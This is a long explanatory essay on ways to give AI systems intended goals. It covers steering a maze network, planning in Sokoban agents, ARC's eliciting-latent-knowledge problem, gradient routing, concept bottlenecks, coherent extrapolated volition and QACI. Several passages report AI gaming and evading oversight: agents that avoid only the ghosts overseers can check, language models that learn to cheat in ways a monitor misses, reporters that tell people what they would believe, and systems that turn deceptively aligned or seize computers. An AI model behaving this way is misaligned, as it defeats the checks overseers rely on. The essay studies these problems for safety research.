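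The researchers then removed the cheese and set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per move, the network would follow a ten-move path exactly only about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6%, although it could still reach the square by a less direct route. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

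This is less than Wentworth's proposal requires. The edit changed where the network represented the cheese, but the network still sought cheese, and retargeting would make it seek something else. Another experiment came closer. The researchers subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese, and the network became much less likely to go to the cheese, often acting as if the cheese weren't there. A similar edit attracted it to the top-right corner. But adding the cheese difference didn't make it seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it avoid the corner.

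These edits changed the network's behaviour without further training, unlike the regret-based methods for preventing a wrong goal. However, Mini and colleagues didn't show that the network plans.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Networks that play Sokoban provide better evidence of planning. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game through reinforcement learning. Unlike AlphaZero, the network has no built-in search or built-in model of the game. It updates its internal state three times before each move.

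Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts on every square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each concept could also have the value "never". They labelled each square by what the agent went on to do. They read each concept with probes that took only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. These probes were much more accurate than similar ones that took the board itself as input.

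When the researchers drew the predicted directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately, as we would expect if it was using the time to improve its plan.

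They then tried to change the plan. To make the network represent direction k at a square, they added the probe's weights for that direction, w_k, to the activity there. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without interference, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" along the short route and those for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

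| Layer edited | Walks the long way | With random weights | Pushes the box the long way | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the first 50 million of 250 million training steps, extra thinking time began to help the agent reliably only once the probes could decode the planning concepts well.

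*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how another network of the same design plans. The network stores its plans in 59 of its 96 channels. Most of those 59 represent movement in a particular direction, so the plans can be read without probes. Erasing what the 59 channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The network's learned weights extend a route one square at a time, and an obstacle produces negative activity that travels back along the route and removes it. If two routes compete, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

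Taufeeque and colleagues could also change the agent's next move more reliably through the channels than through probes. For channels that represent the agent's own movement, they succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for probes. They say this is because the probes also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. When they made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, an agent trained on boards ten squares wide solved one 40 squares wide.

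They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, with an internal planning process and a learned measure of value. It builds routes, rejects bad ones and chooses among the rest, which is most of what the definition requires. But it is a small network that plays one game, so this is weak evidence about whether language models are mesa-optimisers. Neither team gave the agent a new goal, and after every successful edit by Bush and colleagues it was still pushing boxes onto targets.

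### The diamond in the vault

The researchers in these experiments had correct labels because they could compute the chess concepts, knew where the cheese was, and could watch what the Sokoban agent did next. But people may be unable to provide correct labels for a system that knows more than they do.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this difficulty. In its best-known example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. The predictor may represent the theft, because predicting the video requires information about the picture, but people watching the video would see only a diamond.

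The designers therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer "Is the diamond still there?" They show people videos, collect their answers and train the reporter to match them. ARC worries that this training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and bases its answer on that. A human simulator works out what the video will look like, and then what a person would conclude from it.

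Let z be the predictor's state, v(z) the video it predicts, and H(v) the answer a person gives after watching video v. Let T(z) be the truth about the diamond, as far as the predictor represents it. The direct translator outputs T(z) and the human simulator outputs H(v(z)). The labels are also H(v(z)), so the simulator always fits them, while the translator fits them only when the person is right, which is when T(z) = H(v(z)).

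Suppose the designers collect 10,000 answers, ten of which are wrong because a fake picture fooled people. The simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the translator matches 9,990, so training favours the simulator. If the designers find and remove those ten, the two reporters tie. Collecting more answers of the same kind can never make the translator score higher than the simulator.

Giving people more information doesn't solve the problem either. If the designers add a second camera and correct the ten labels, a reporter that simulates people with one camera now makes ten mistakes, but a reporter that simulates people with two cameras makes none. The second reporter will still give the wrong answer when a thief fools both cameras. ARC expects the same difficulty if people have more time to think or help from other AIs.

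*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the difference using two models of the world, the predictor's and the person's. The direct translator matches the hidden variables in one model to those in the other. The simulator matches only the observations, then uses the person's model to guess the rest. As with the diamond maximiser, a mapping that preserves the observations can still lose what people care about.

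Retargeting could go seriously wrong if the designers mistook the concept "a person would think the diamond is in the vault" for the concept "the diamond is in the vault". If they made that the goal of the search, fooling the camera would achieve it just as well as stopping the thief.

### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

Researchers have tried to add a rule to training that would favour the translator. One suggestion in ARC's *ELK prize results* relies on the translator giving different answers for a real diamond and a convincing picture, whereas the simulator answers "yes" for both. Training could therefore reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, or depend more on the predictor's state. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that randomises its behaviour, which can make its answers vary widely without reporting anything about the diamond.

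Another suggestion is to train the reporter so that nobody could use its internal state to predict what a person would believe. Its author had not fully checked whether the proposal survived ARC's earlier counterexamples. One difficulty is that people are usually right in the training cases, so a reporter that represents the truth also makes people's beliefs easy to predict, and training would penalise the translator too.

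Designers could also keep the reporter simple, because simulating a person's reasoning sounds harder than reading off a fact the predictor has already computed. A result from AlphaZero offers some support for this idea. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe was most wrong in predicting Stockfish's score. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish finds such captures by searching, so its score for the position doesn't have to include them. The probe was too simple to reproduce the score exactly, and its errors seem to reveal something that AlphaZero's network represented but Stockfish's scores left out.

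But AlphaZero had no need to represent Stockfish's evaluations. A model that has learned from human writing probably does represent what people believe, so even a very simple reporter could read those beliefs instead of the truth. Favouring simple reporters could also count against the translator, which may need a long program if the predictor represents the vault in terms very unlike ours.

### Whether a perfect method would prove too much

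One response to ARC argues that a fully reliable method would need information about human values that its training data don't contain. Such a method, which the response calls an automated ontology identifier, would learn from a set of easy cases that people have labelled correctly. It would always produce a reporter that never says "yes" when the answer is "no", and that correctly says "yes" in at least one case outside the set. The designers could add that case to the training data and run the method again. Repeating this would eventually give them a reporter that could answer the question in every case.

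The response tests this idea with an operation that turns a dog into its mirror image, down to its molecules. The dog would look healthy but would starve, because it couldn't live on any food found on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, though, would be as good as the original. To exclude the mirror-image dog from "healthy", the method apparently needs information about what we value in dogs, which the easy cases don't contain.

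Critics reply that the reporter doesn't have to answer every question. It could output "ambiguous" for the dog, and a planner could use only plans for which the answer was clearly "yes". The process might also stop once it had covered everything that followed fairly directly from the labelled cases. Those who made the argument answer that a method with such a limit wouldn't meet their definition, but they admit they haven't proved that no method could meet it.

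The critics seem right about the stolen diamond. Whether it is in the vault doesn't depend on anyone's values, even if nobody can see it. The argument is stronger for cases like carbon-14, where people haven't decided what the concept covers. Small errors also accumulate with repetition. If each round had a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that 100 rounds were all correct would be only 37%.

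### Whether there is a goal to replace

Even if we could read the world-model perfectly, we would still have to redirect the search, and some of Wentworth's critics doubt that a trained system's search would work equally well for any goal. No system can examine 10^100 possible plans, so an efficient one might generate ten promising plans and choose the best. If training has taught it to generate plans for its old goal, changing how it chooses will only give us whichever of those ten best suits the new goal.

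The chess program Stockfish combines a search that could serve any goal with specialised rules for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone wanted it to maximise the number of pawns it ever had, neither those rules nor its tables of solved endgames would help. Similarly, engineers could make AlphaZero's tree search maximise something else, but its network would still suggest moves that tend to win.

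Wentworth replies that a system can work out shortcuts for a new goal. In a maze, it could ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to any destination as a rough guide. He also points out that people work out how to do very different tasks at work, which suggests that they have a search process that accepts new goals. Such a process would call itself repeatedly to solve smaller problems, and developers would need to replace only the goal of the outermost call. One critic accepts that a system could work this way, but still expects real systems to depend more on what they have learned about their particular tasks.

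The game-playing networks give the critics some support. The maze network has more than one goal, and more cheese-tracking machinery than the researchers could find. Taufeeque and colleagues found no penalty for length in the Sokoban network's plans, even though the network lost 0.1 points of reward for every step in training. It favours short routes because it tends to choose whichever route connects a box to a target first, and short routes connect sooner. Developers who wanted it to stop favouring short routes would have to change how routes grow, because they would find no length penalty to set to zero.

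### What the system does in the meantime

A system trained by reinforcement learning is already pursuing some goal while its designers wait for it to develop the right concept. This is harmless in a chess program, but a more capable system could act on a proxy in ways that are hard to undo. It might also become deceptively aligned to stop its designers from replacing its goal.

Waiting for a system to form good concepts may also mean waiting until it is dangerously capable. In AlphaZero, many concepts became readable while its play was changing fastest. The Sokoban agent began to benefit from extra thinking time as its plans became readable. In both cases, researchers couldn't have got the clear concept without also getting much of the ability.

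Wentworth proposes retargeting the search repeatedly during training, starting when the search is only partly formed. Developers could begin with the nearest available concept and replace it as better ones appear. Others suggest keeping the system in a sandbox early in training, a closed environment where its actions can't do much harm. With either measure, developers must still recognise the right concept when it appears, and a system in a sandbox may learn little about the things its designers want it to optimise for.

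In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis proposes building a world-model with no agent attached, so that people could study its concepts without anything pursuing a goal. He is cautiously optimistic, but says that a world-model powerful enough to be useful would be the product of strong optimisation, which is dangerous in itself. The process that built it would also have to not develop aims of its own.

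## Reserving a place for a concept before training

A concept is hard to find inside a trained network partly because nobody chose where it would form. Engineers could pick a location in advance and arrange training so that the concept forms there. They would then know where to attach a motive. Similarly, a genome can specify where a gosling's predictor sends its output without specifying how the gosling will encode its mother.

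Designers can reserve a place for a concept by controlling which parts of the network learn from which examples. They can also route the network's decisions through variables they have named.

### Controlling where a network learns

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a method of the first kind. The result made Alex Turner, one of the researchers, more willing to believe that a genome could reach learned concepts.

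In ordinary training, every example can change every weight in the network. Gradient descent changes a weight w by −η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss on the current example and η is the learning rate. Gradient routing multiplies this change by a number α, which the engineers choose for each kind of example and each part of the network:

w ← w − η·α·∂L/∂w

If α is 1, the weight learns as usual, and if α is 0, the example leaves it unchanged. The whole network still helps to produce the answer, because α affects only the learning. (Cloud and colleagues usually apply α to the error signal as it passes back through a layer, which scales the changes to the weights that feed into that layer.)

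Suppose a tiny network outputs u + v for any nourishing item, and the correct output is 1. With a loss of ½(u + v − 1)², the gradient for each weight is u + v − 1. Both weights start at 0, η is 0.5, and the engineers have reserved u for nourishment. The first item has a label, so α is 1 for u and 0 for v. The gradient is −1, which raises u to 0.5 and leaves v at 0. A second labelled item raises u to 0.75. The third nourishing item has no label, so training updates both weights. The gradient is now −0.25, so each weight rises by 0.125, which brings u to 0.875 and v to 0.125. The output is now correct, so further nourishing items change neither weight.

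If the engineers then delete u, the network's output falls to 0.125. Without routing, the first item would have raised both weights to 0.5, and deleting u would have left half the knowledge in place. Discarding the labelled items and training v alone on unlabelled ones would have been even worse, because v would have kept rising towards 1.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved part can handle a kind of example, little error remains for the rest of the network to learn from, so a few labels can influence where the network stores what it learns from many unlabelled examples.

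### Digits, California and diamonds

In their first experiment, a network compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructed the pictures from those numbers. The researchers routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the other 16. They then trained a separate decoder that received only the second 16. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 for the digits 5 to 9 but 0.32 for 0 to 4, for which it produced nearly the same image every time.

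The split also depended on penalties that kept the 32 numbers small and discouraged the two halves from varying together. Without any penalty, the second half was no more useful for one group of digits than for the other. Digits share many strokes, so ordinary training does little to separate them. When the researchers trained an ordinary network on the digits 5 to 9 alone, a decoder could reconstruct 0 to 4 just as well as 5 to 9. In a harder task, sorting photographs into 100 classes, a similar split considerably reduced the network's accuracy.

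Cloud and colleagues next trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Its layers pass information through a long list of numbers, and the researchers reserved the first number for California. Whenever the next word was "California", learning in 13 of the model's 20 layers could affect only that number. After training, they changed the number by a fixed amount while the model wrote five short passages. Four mentioned California, including one that described its wine industry as the third largest industry in Florida. The fifth was about the nervous system.

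The word most closely associated with the reserved number was "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", with "Japan", "almonds" and "Schwarzenegger" further down the list. The researchers had routed only one word, so they reasonably regard this as evidence that routing can capture more than its labels cover. It also means that they chose where to put the concept but didn't fully control what it included. The number seems to represent something like "places, especially American states, and above all California".

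A broad concept is useful if the aim is to delete it. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed words typical of stories about trees and forests to some extra neurons, which they later removed. When some of these stories had no labels, removing the neurons made the model worse at tree and forest stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. But the damage spread to other stories. In one, a girl and an old lady find a boy's lost toy "under a big", with the noun missing.

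The experiment closest to giving a system a goal used a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The researchers wanted an agent that went to the diamond and avoided the ghost, but in some episodes they could not tell which of the two it had reached. The agent could see in advance which squares they could check.

They gave the network two modules and a gate that mixed the modules' outputs, and they rewarded the agent for reaching either the diamond or the ghost. When they knew that the agent had reached the diamond, only the diamond module learned from that episode, and when they knew that it had reached the ghost, only the ghost module did. The whole network learned from the remaining episodes. After training, they set the gate so that only the diamond module was active.

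This worked to some extent even when they could check each square only 1% of the time. At 5%, it did about as well as the alternatives at 30%. One alternative was to punish the agent for reaching the ghost whenever they could see it. That agent learned to avoid ghosts that they could check and to go to any other ghost that was closer than the diamond. The agent with routing had no incentive to do this, because its reward was the same whether or not anyone was checking. However, it would walk into a ghost that lay on the shortest path to the diamond, so at 10% oversight it scored about 0.2 lower than an agent trained on a random tenth of the episodes, all correctly labelled.

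The agent could tell the objects apart from the start, so it wasn't missing the concept. The task was also very simple. Cloud and colleagues point out that the method relies on the network behaving sensibly after the researchers switch off part of it, and a more complicated network might not.

### Missing and mistaken labels in larger models

Later researchers have mostly used routing to collect dangerous knowledge in one place so that they can delete it. Their experiments also test how good the labels need to be, which matters when reserving a place for a concept.

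Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved a small part of each model for Spanish. Training on text labelled as Spanish could change only the reserved part. Some of the English text was also labelled, and the researchers switched off the reserved part when training on this text so that the model learned to work without that part. Training on unlabelled text in either language could change the whole model.

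In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. So less than 1% of what the unlabelled text could have taught had leaked into the rest of the network. In their largest model for this test, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more.

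They then removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, where articles on other subjects also contain some biology. At any given level of general knowledge, their model had less knowledge of biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and less even than one trained without the biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles. The method slowed training on general knowledge by about 5% or 6%.

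*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models with separate modules reserved for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With correct labels, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. The researchers also trained an 800-million-parameter model with half the labels removed. After they deleted its modules, it predicted text on the deleted subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training. A model trained without the labelled text did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Neither figure could fall to zero, because general knowledge of language helps with any subject.

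In both studies, the researchers removed labels at random, though the Wikipedia labels also contained errors. People's mistakes usually follow a pattern, and Roland and colleagues list this as an open question. Ward, Hu and colleagues studied such a pattern in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), using monitors that could recognise some ways of cheating on a task but never others. When they penalised the cheating that a monitor flagged, language models learned to cheat in ways it missed. When they instead routed the flagged cases to an extra part of the network and deleted that part after training, most of the cheating disappeared, including kinds the monitor couldn't detect.

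It isn't clear why this works. Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly each example changed each part of their model, and found that unlabelled Spanish mainly changed the part reserved for Spanish, as absorption would predict. Ward and colleagues didn't find such a clear separation in their preliminary tests. They suggest that a model already earning rewards from one kind of cheating may gain less from discovering another. If so, their result is weak evidence that the extra part had acquired a general concept of cheating. They also warn that deleting the extra part can remove useful skills, and that deletion fails if what that part learns from flagged cases doesn't extend to unflagged ones.

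### Naming the variables in advance

A concept bottleneck model gives the designers more direct control. They choose a list of concepts and label each training example with them. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes the model as two functions. The first turns an input x into predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x), and the second uses only those predictions to produce the answer, ŷ = f(ĉ).

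For example, a forager's designers could require it to score each item for sweetness, ripeness and nourishment, and to decide whether to eat the item from those three scores alone. They would know which score represented nourishment and could correct it when it was wrong. In terms of the representability argument, they would have designed φ themselves, so that the part that chooses always receives different scores for items that differ in nourishment.

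A variable can carry more information than its name suggests. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to predict whether someone is male, and encodes the name of a basketball team in its variable for "young". Suppose the variable is 0.95 for young people wearing the team's shirt and 0.90 for other young people. Both numbers correctly indicate that the person is young, but the second function can use the difference to guess the person's sex. Researchers call this leakage. It doesn't make the answers worse, so it is easy to miss. One test is to give the second function only concepts that should be irrelevant to the task, and see whether it can still predict the answer.

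According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), some leakage remains even if every variable is rounded to 0 or 1, which removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.90. A model could call a few older people young because they are wearing the shirt. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds that leakage makes it harder to intervene. If the designers change "young" to "old", they may also erase the information about the team.

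*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by their leakage, which is how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. The standard design scored 0.052, and two more elaborate ones scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, because it worked out the answer from the image and not from its concepts. These figures come from a single training run, but they show that a low leakage score doesn't mean a system uses the concepts its designers named to reach its answer.

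Some designs deliberately let other information bypass the named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that models can become much less accurate without such a bypass. If the designers' list of concepts leaves out something that matters for the task, training will favour any route that lets the missing information reach the answer.

Leakage could do more harm in a planner than in a classifier. Suppose the forager's "nourishing" variable is 0.95 for nourishing food in red packets and 0.90 for other nourishing food. If the forager simply eats anything above 0.5, it will treat the two alike, but if it plans for the highest value, it will seek out red packets.

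### Building the variables by hand

Designers could avoid learned labels by writing part of the world-model themselves. If an AI used a hand-coded physics simulation, a data structure would contain the grains of sand, and a goal of counting them could refer to that structure directly. This approach is much like the diamond maximiser with a fixed physics, and it fails in the same way if the programmers are wrong about what sand is.

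A compromise is to fix only the general form of the model and let the system learn the rest. The designers might require the model to represent space and time in a standard way, so that they could look up a particular place in it and check for sand. Nobody knows whether a capable system could work under such a restriction, and simulating the world in that much detail would take far too much computation. People who favour this approach also concede that it suits sand better than goodness, because goodness has no location.

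### What fills the reserved place

Before training, a network has no concept of virology or nourishment. Gradient routing and concept bottlenecks can both reserve a place for such a concept, and training can then supply it. But, as with teaching through documents, the designers need to have the concept themselves. Otherwise they can't specify which examples to route to the reserved place or what value the bottleneck's named variable should take.

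Consistently wrong labels seem to be a bigger problem than missing ones. If fake pictures fool the people who label the examples, as in the vault, the network will probably learn "looks like a diamond to people" in the place reserved for diamonds, so the engineers will know where the concept is, but it will be the wrong concept.

Even correct labels don't settle whether a concept includes some related cases, such as carbon-14 for diamonds or Oregon for California. Someone deleting a concept may be happy to remove a few related things with it, but a planner pursuing the concept could spend all its effort on those related things.

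The engineers would also have to connect the reserved place to the system's motivation and keep its meaning stable. In the grid experiment, the researchers chose between two learned patterns of behaviour rather than giving a planner a new concept to aim at. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation between their modules would survive later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions.

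The place may not need to exist from the beginning. Ward and colleagues added theirs to models that had already been trained, and left the original weights unchanged. Engineers who can't yet recognise a concept could therefore add a place for it once they can, although the system would lack that goal until then.

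## Defining the target by description

To write documents about a concept, look for it inside a network or reserve a place for it, designers must be able to recognise the concept themselves. They could instead describe how to find the target, even if neither they nor the system can yet identify it. People often set goals this way, as when a detective sets out to catch whoever stole the diamond before she has a suspect.

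### Gold and water before chemistry

Many philosophers used to think that a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. On this view, "water" in 1750 meant something like "the clear, tasteless liquid in rivers". Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), and Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), argued that speakers instead start from samples, such as the contents of a lake, and use a word like "water" for anything that is the same kind of stuff. What the samples are made of then determines what else counts as water, even if nobody knows what they are made of.

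Putnam imagines a planet just like Earth except that its rivers contain another compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. In 1750 nobody could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam thinks that people on Earth were still talking about H₂O, and people on the other planet about XYZ. Someone on Earth who called a barrel of XYZ "water" would have been wrong, and chemists could later have shown why.

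A merchant in 1750 who wanted gold wanted the element with 79 protons, although he had no concept of a proton. His case counts against the strong claim that a system needs a full concept of something before it can aim at it. Suppose a ring costs 80 coins, and he thinks it has a 90% chance of being gold. It is worth 100 coins to him if it is gold and nothing otherwise. If he buys it untested, he gains 10 coins on average. If he can test it first and buy it only if it is gold, he gains 18 on average, so he would pay up to 8 coins for the test, whereas a merchant who only wanted shiny yellow rings would pay nothing for it.

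As long as two rings lead the merchant to the same beliefs, he still has to treat them alike, as the representability argument implies. But his world-model allows for a hidden difference between them, so he can look for evidence of it, which a forager that registers only sweetness can't do.

The merchant also needs some idea of what "the same stuff" means, and the samples don't fully settle this. Jade turned out to be two minerals with different structures, and people kept calling both jade. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron, raises the same question as carbon-14 diamonds.

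Other people can supply some of the knowledge a speaker lacks. Putnam admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still talk about elms because other people knew the difference. He could presumably also have planted an elm by asking a gardener.

### Learning to value music

Values are harder to point to than metals, because someone who doesn't yet appreciate a thing may not see what is good about the samples. The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses people in this position in *Aspiration* (2018). One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to value classical music, although she can't yet hear what is valuable in it.

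The student can't be acting on a full grasp of the value, since she is taking the class to acquire it. She may make herself listen with a promise of chocolate, or by thinking of a teacher she admires. But if chocolate and the teacher's approval were all she got out of the class, she would feel she had failed. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning they anticipate a value she expects to understand better later. Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, in which someone pursues a goal they already understand, such as wealth.

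The forager and the student both act on proxies, but the student regards hers as temporary. If an AI also treated its current goal as temporary, its designers might be able to start with a rough concept and improve it later. However, the student has teachers and recordings to correct her, and her ear changes as she listens. With only a teacher's praise to guide her, she might just learn to enjoy whatever the teacher praises and think she had succeeded. Callard explains how a person can rationally pursue a value they don't yet fully grasp, but not how to build a machine that does.

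### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes giving an AI a goal that people don't yet fully understand. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, to take box A, from his volition, to have the box with the diamond. Someone who knew where the diamond was and gave Fred box A wouldn't be helping him.

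Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what program Fred would want a safe AI to have. Fred would need years of education to answer, including on moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. He might become someone his present self wouldn't recognise, and a different course of events might lead him to write a different program. But some of his present wishes already apply to AI. He wouldn't want one to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

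Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together", so far as their wishes would then agree. He uses three measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are, muddle is how much those wishes conflict with each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person today.

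Fred would agree at once that he wants box B, so the distance is short. Now suppose he decides to kill a man called Steve out of hatred, but says he is doing it to protect other people. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to stop hating anyone. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition, but he calls the distance medium because reaching that conclusion takes more steps.

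People's wishes are weighted by strength and clarity, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI should also need more agreement to do something than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying it. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

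*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation, can end up empty. The hunter-gatherer's present wishes seem unlikely to guarantee that he would come to care about the computer scientist's question. His extrapolated wishes may depend at least as much on the education he gets as on who he is now. Yudkowsky would count this as spread and have the AI leave such choices open, but if most of the important questions turned out this way, the AI would have little guidance.

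Yudkowsky doesn't give a formula for extrapolation. He notes that a programmer could use the word "extrapolation" for a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the movements of its leaves. He expects people to teach a generally intelligent AI how to extrapolate, because writing an ordinary program to do it would be hopeless. Such an AI would therefore need concepts like "the person Fred wishes he were" and a motive connected to them.

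### A person with unlimited time to think

EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the term as any attempt to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a short version in which the utility U(w) of a world w is how good a given person would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI should take the action a with the highest expected utility, E[U(w) | do(a)]. The formula doesn't define do(a), the supposition that the AI takes action a, but the article argues that people could leave the AI to work that out too.

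*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tried to make the definition precise. Christiano doesn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he says that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

*formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, describes a definition that uses recordings of a real person's brain and specifies a search for a model that explains them. The definition then places this modelled person in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power. The person can make the environment pleasant, create a community to work with and think for as long as necessary. At the end the process outputs a number, and the real AI tries to make that number as large as possible. The modelled people can simulate the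 AI and make the number depend on what it does.

The AI only has to reason about the likely result of this process, not run it, as we do when we conclude that the modelled person would give a low number to a world full of torture. Christiano hopes that an AI as clever as us could reach the same conclusion, perhaps by watching people or asking them.

One participant tests this with a variation in which the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a short code that is easy to compute from the recordings but infeasible to reverse. The definition specifies a search through all possible recordings for those that match the hash. It picks out the same person as before, so torture is just as bad under it. But an AI that can't reverse the hash couldn't work this out from the formula alone. It would first have to discover which real person had produced the hash. An exact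 definition may therefore give an AI no practical guidance until the AI connects it with the world.

Another objection is that the person doing the thinking, with complete control over their surroundings, might spend forever on pleasure or go mad. Christiano agrees that a person who discovered they were hypothetical might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. The AI could also do great damage before it understood its goal, for example by seizing computers to work it out.

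Christiano later described a different definition, in which the AI predicts what people in realistic futures would say they wanted for their own lives. Those people would be much more like us and should be easier for the AI to predict. But someone in such a future might realise that something had gone wrong earlier but not want to report it, because the AI would then choose a future in which that person didn't exist.

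### A question, a day and an answer

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) identifies the person by files on a computer instead of brain recordings. Before the main AI starts, a program generates a large file of random data, the "question", and shows it to someone. A day later, that person saves another file, the "answer". What they write doesn't matter much, because the files only mark a place in history where a question goes in and an answer comes out. The AI's goal depends on what the person would have written in answer to a different question.

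In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson turn this into a formula that doesn't mention people or computers. The formula covers every universe that a quantum computer could simulate from some starting state, and searches each one for the question file. To find a file b in a state of the world ω, it needs two programs, f and g. Program f splits ω into the file and everything else, τ, so that f(ω) = (b, τ). Program g combines τ with any other file b′ of the same length to make a new state of the world. Running f on that new state must return b′ and τ, so f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ) for every b′.

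In a simple example, the world has four bits. The first two are the question, the third represents the person, and the fourth is the answer. At each step the answer becomes 1 if the question is 01 and the person's bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. The real world is 1010, so the question is 10. One pair of programs separates the first two bits from the last two. If we use it to change the question to 01, we get 0110, which becomes 0111 at the next step, so the person's answer to 01 is 1.

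Another pair of programs stores the person's bit by recording whether it matches the first bit of the question. In the real world both are 1, so they match. When we change the question to 01, its first bit becomes 0, so the person's bit must also become 0 to keep the match. The new world is 0100, and the answer at the next step is 0. This pair passes the consistency test even though it changes the person along with the question.

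The formula therefore gives more weight to programs that are simple and fast, and to replacements that leave a world with much the same past as the real one. A replacement that also changed the person would usually get less weight. Leake and Persson also include two large sets of observations, one recorded before the question file and one after it, to help identify the right universe. Even so, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, which describes an earlier version, predicts that programs for extracting a file would return "garbage" in the vast majority of other worlds. The hope is that the correct cases would stand out from this noise.

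After locating the question file, the formula replaces it with a real question, such as a request for a good way to score actions, and searches the future of the altered world for the answer. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so the formula covers every possible answer and gives more weight to those that are easier to locate. Each answer must come with a signature, a string of about two billion bits calculated from the answer and the question. A string that long is very unlikely to appear unless someone has calculated it.

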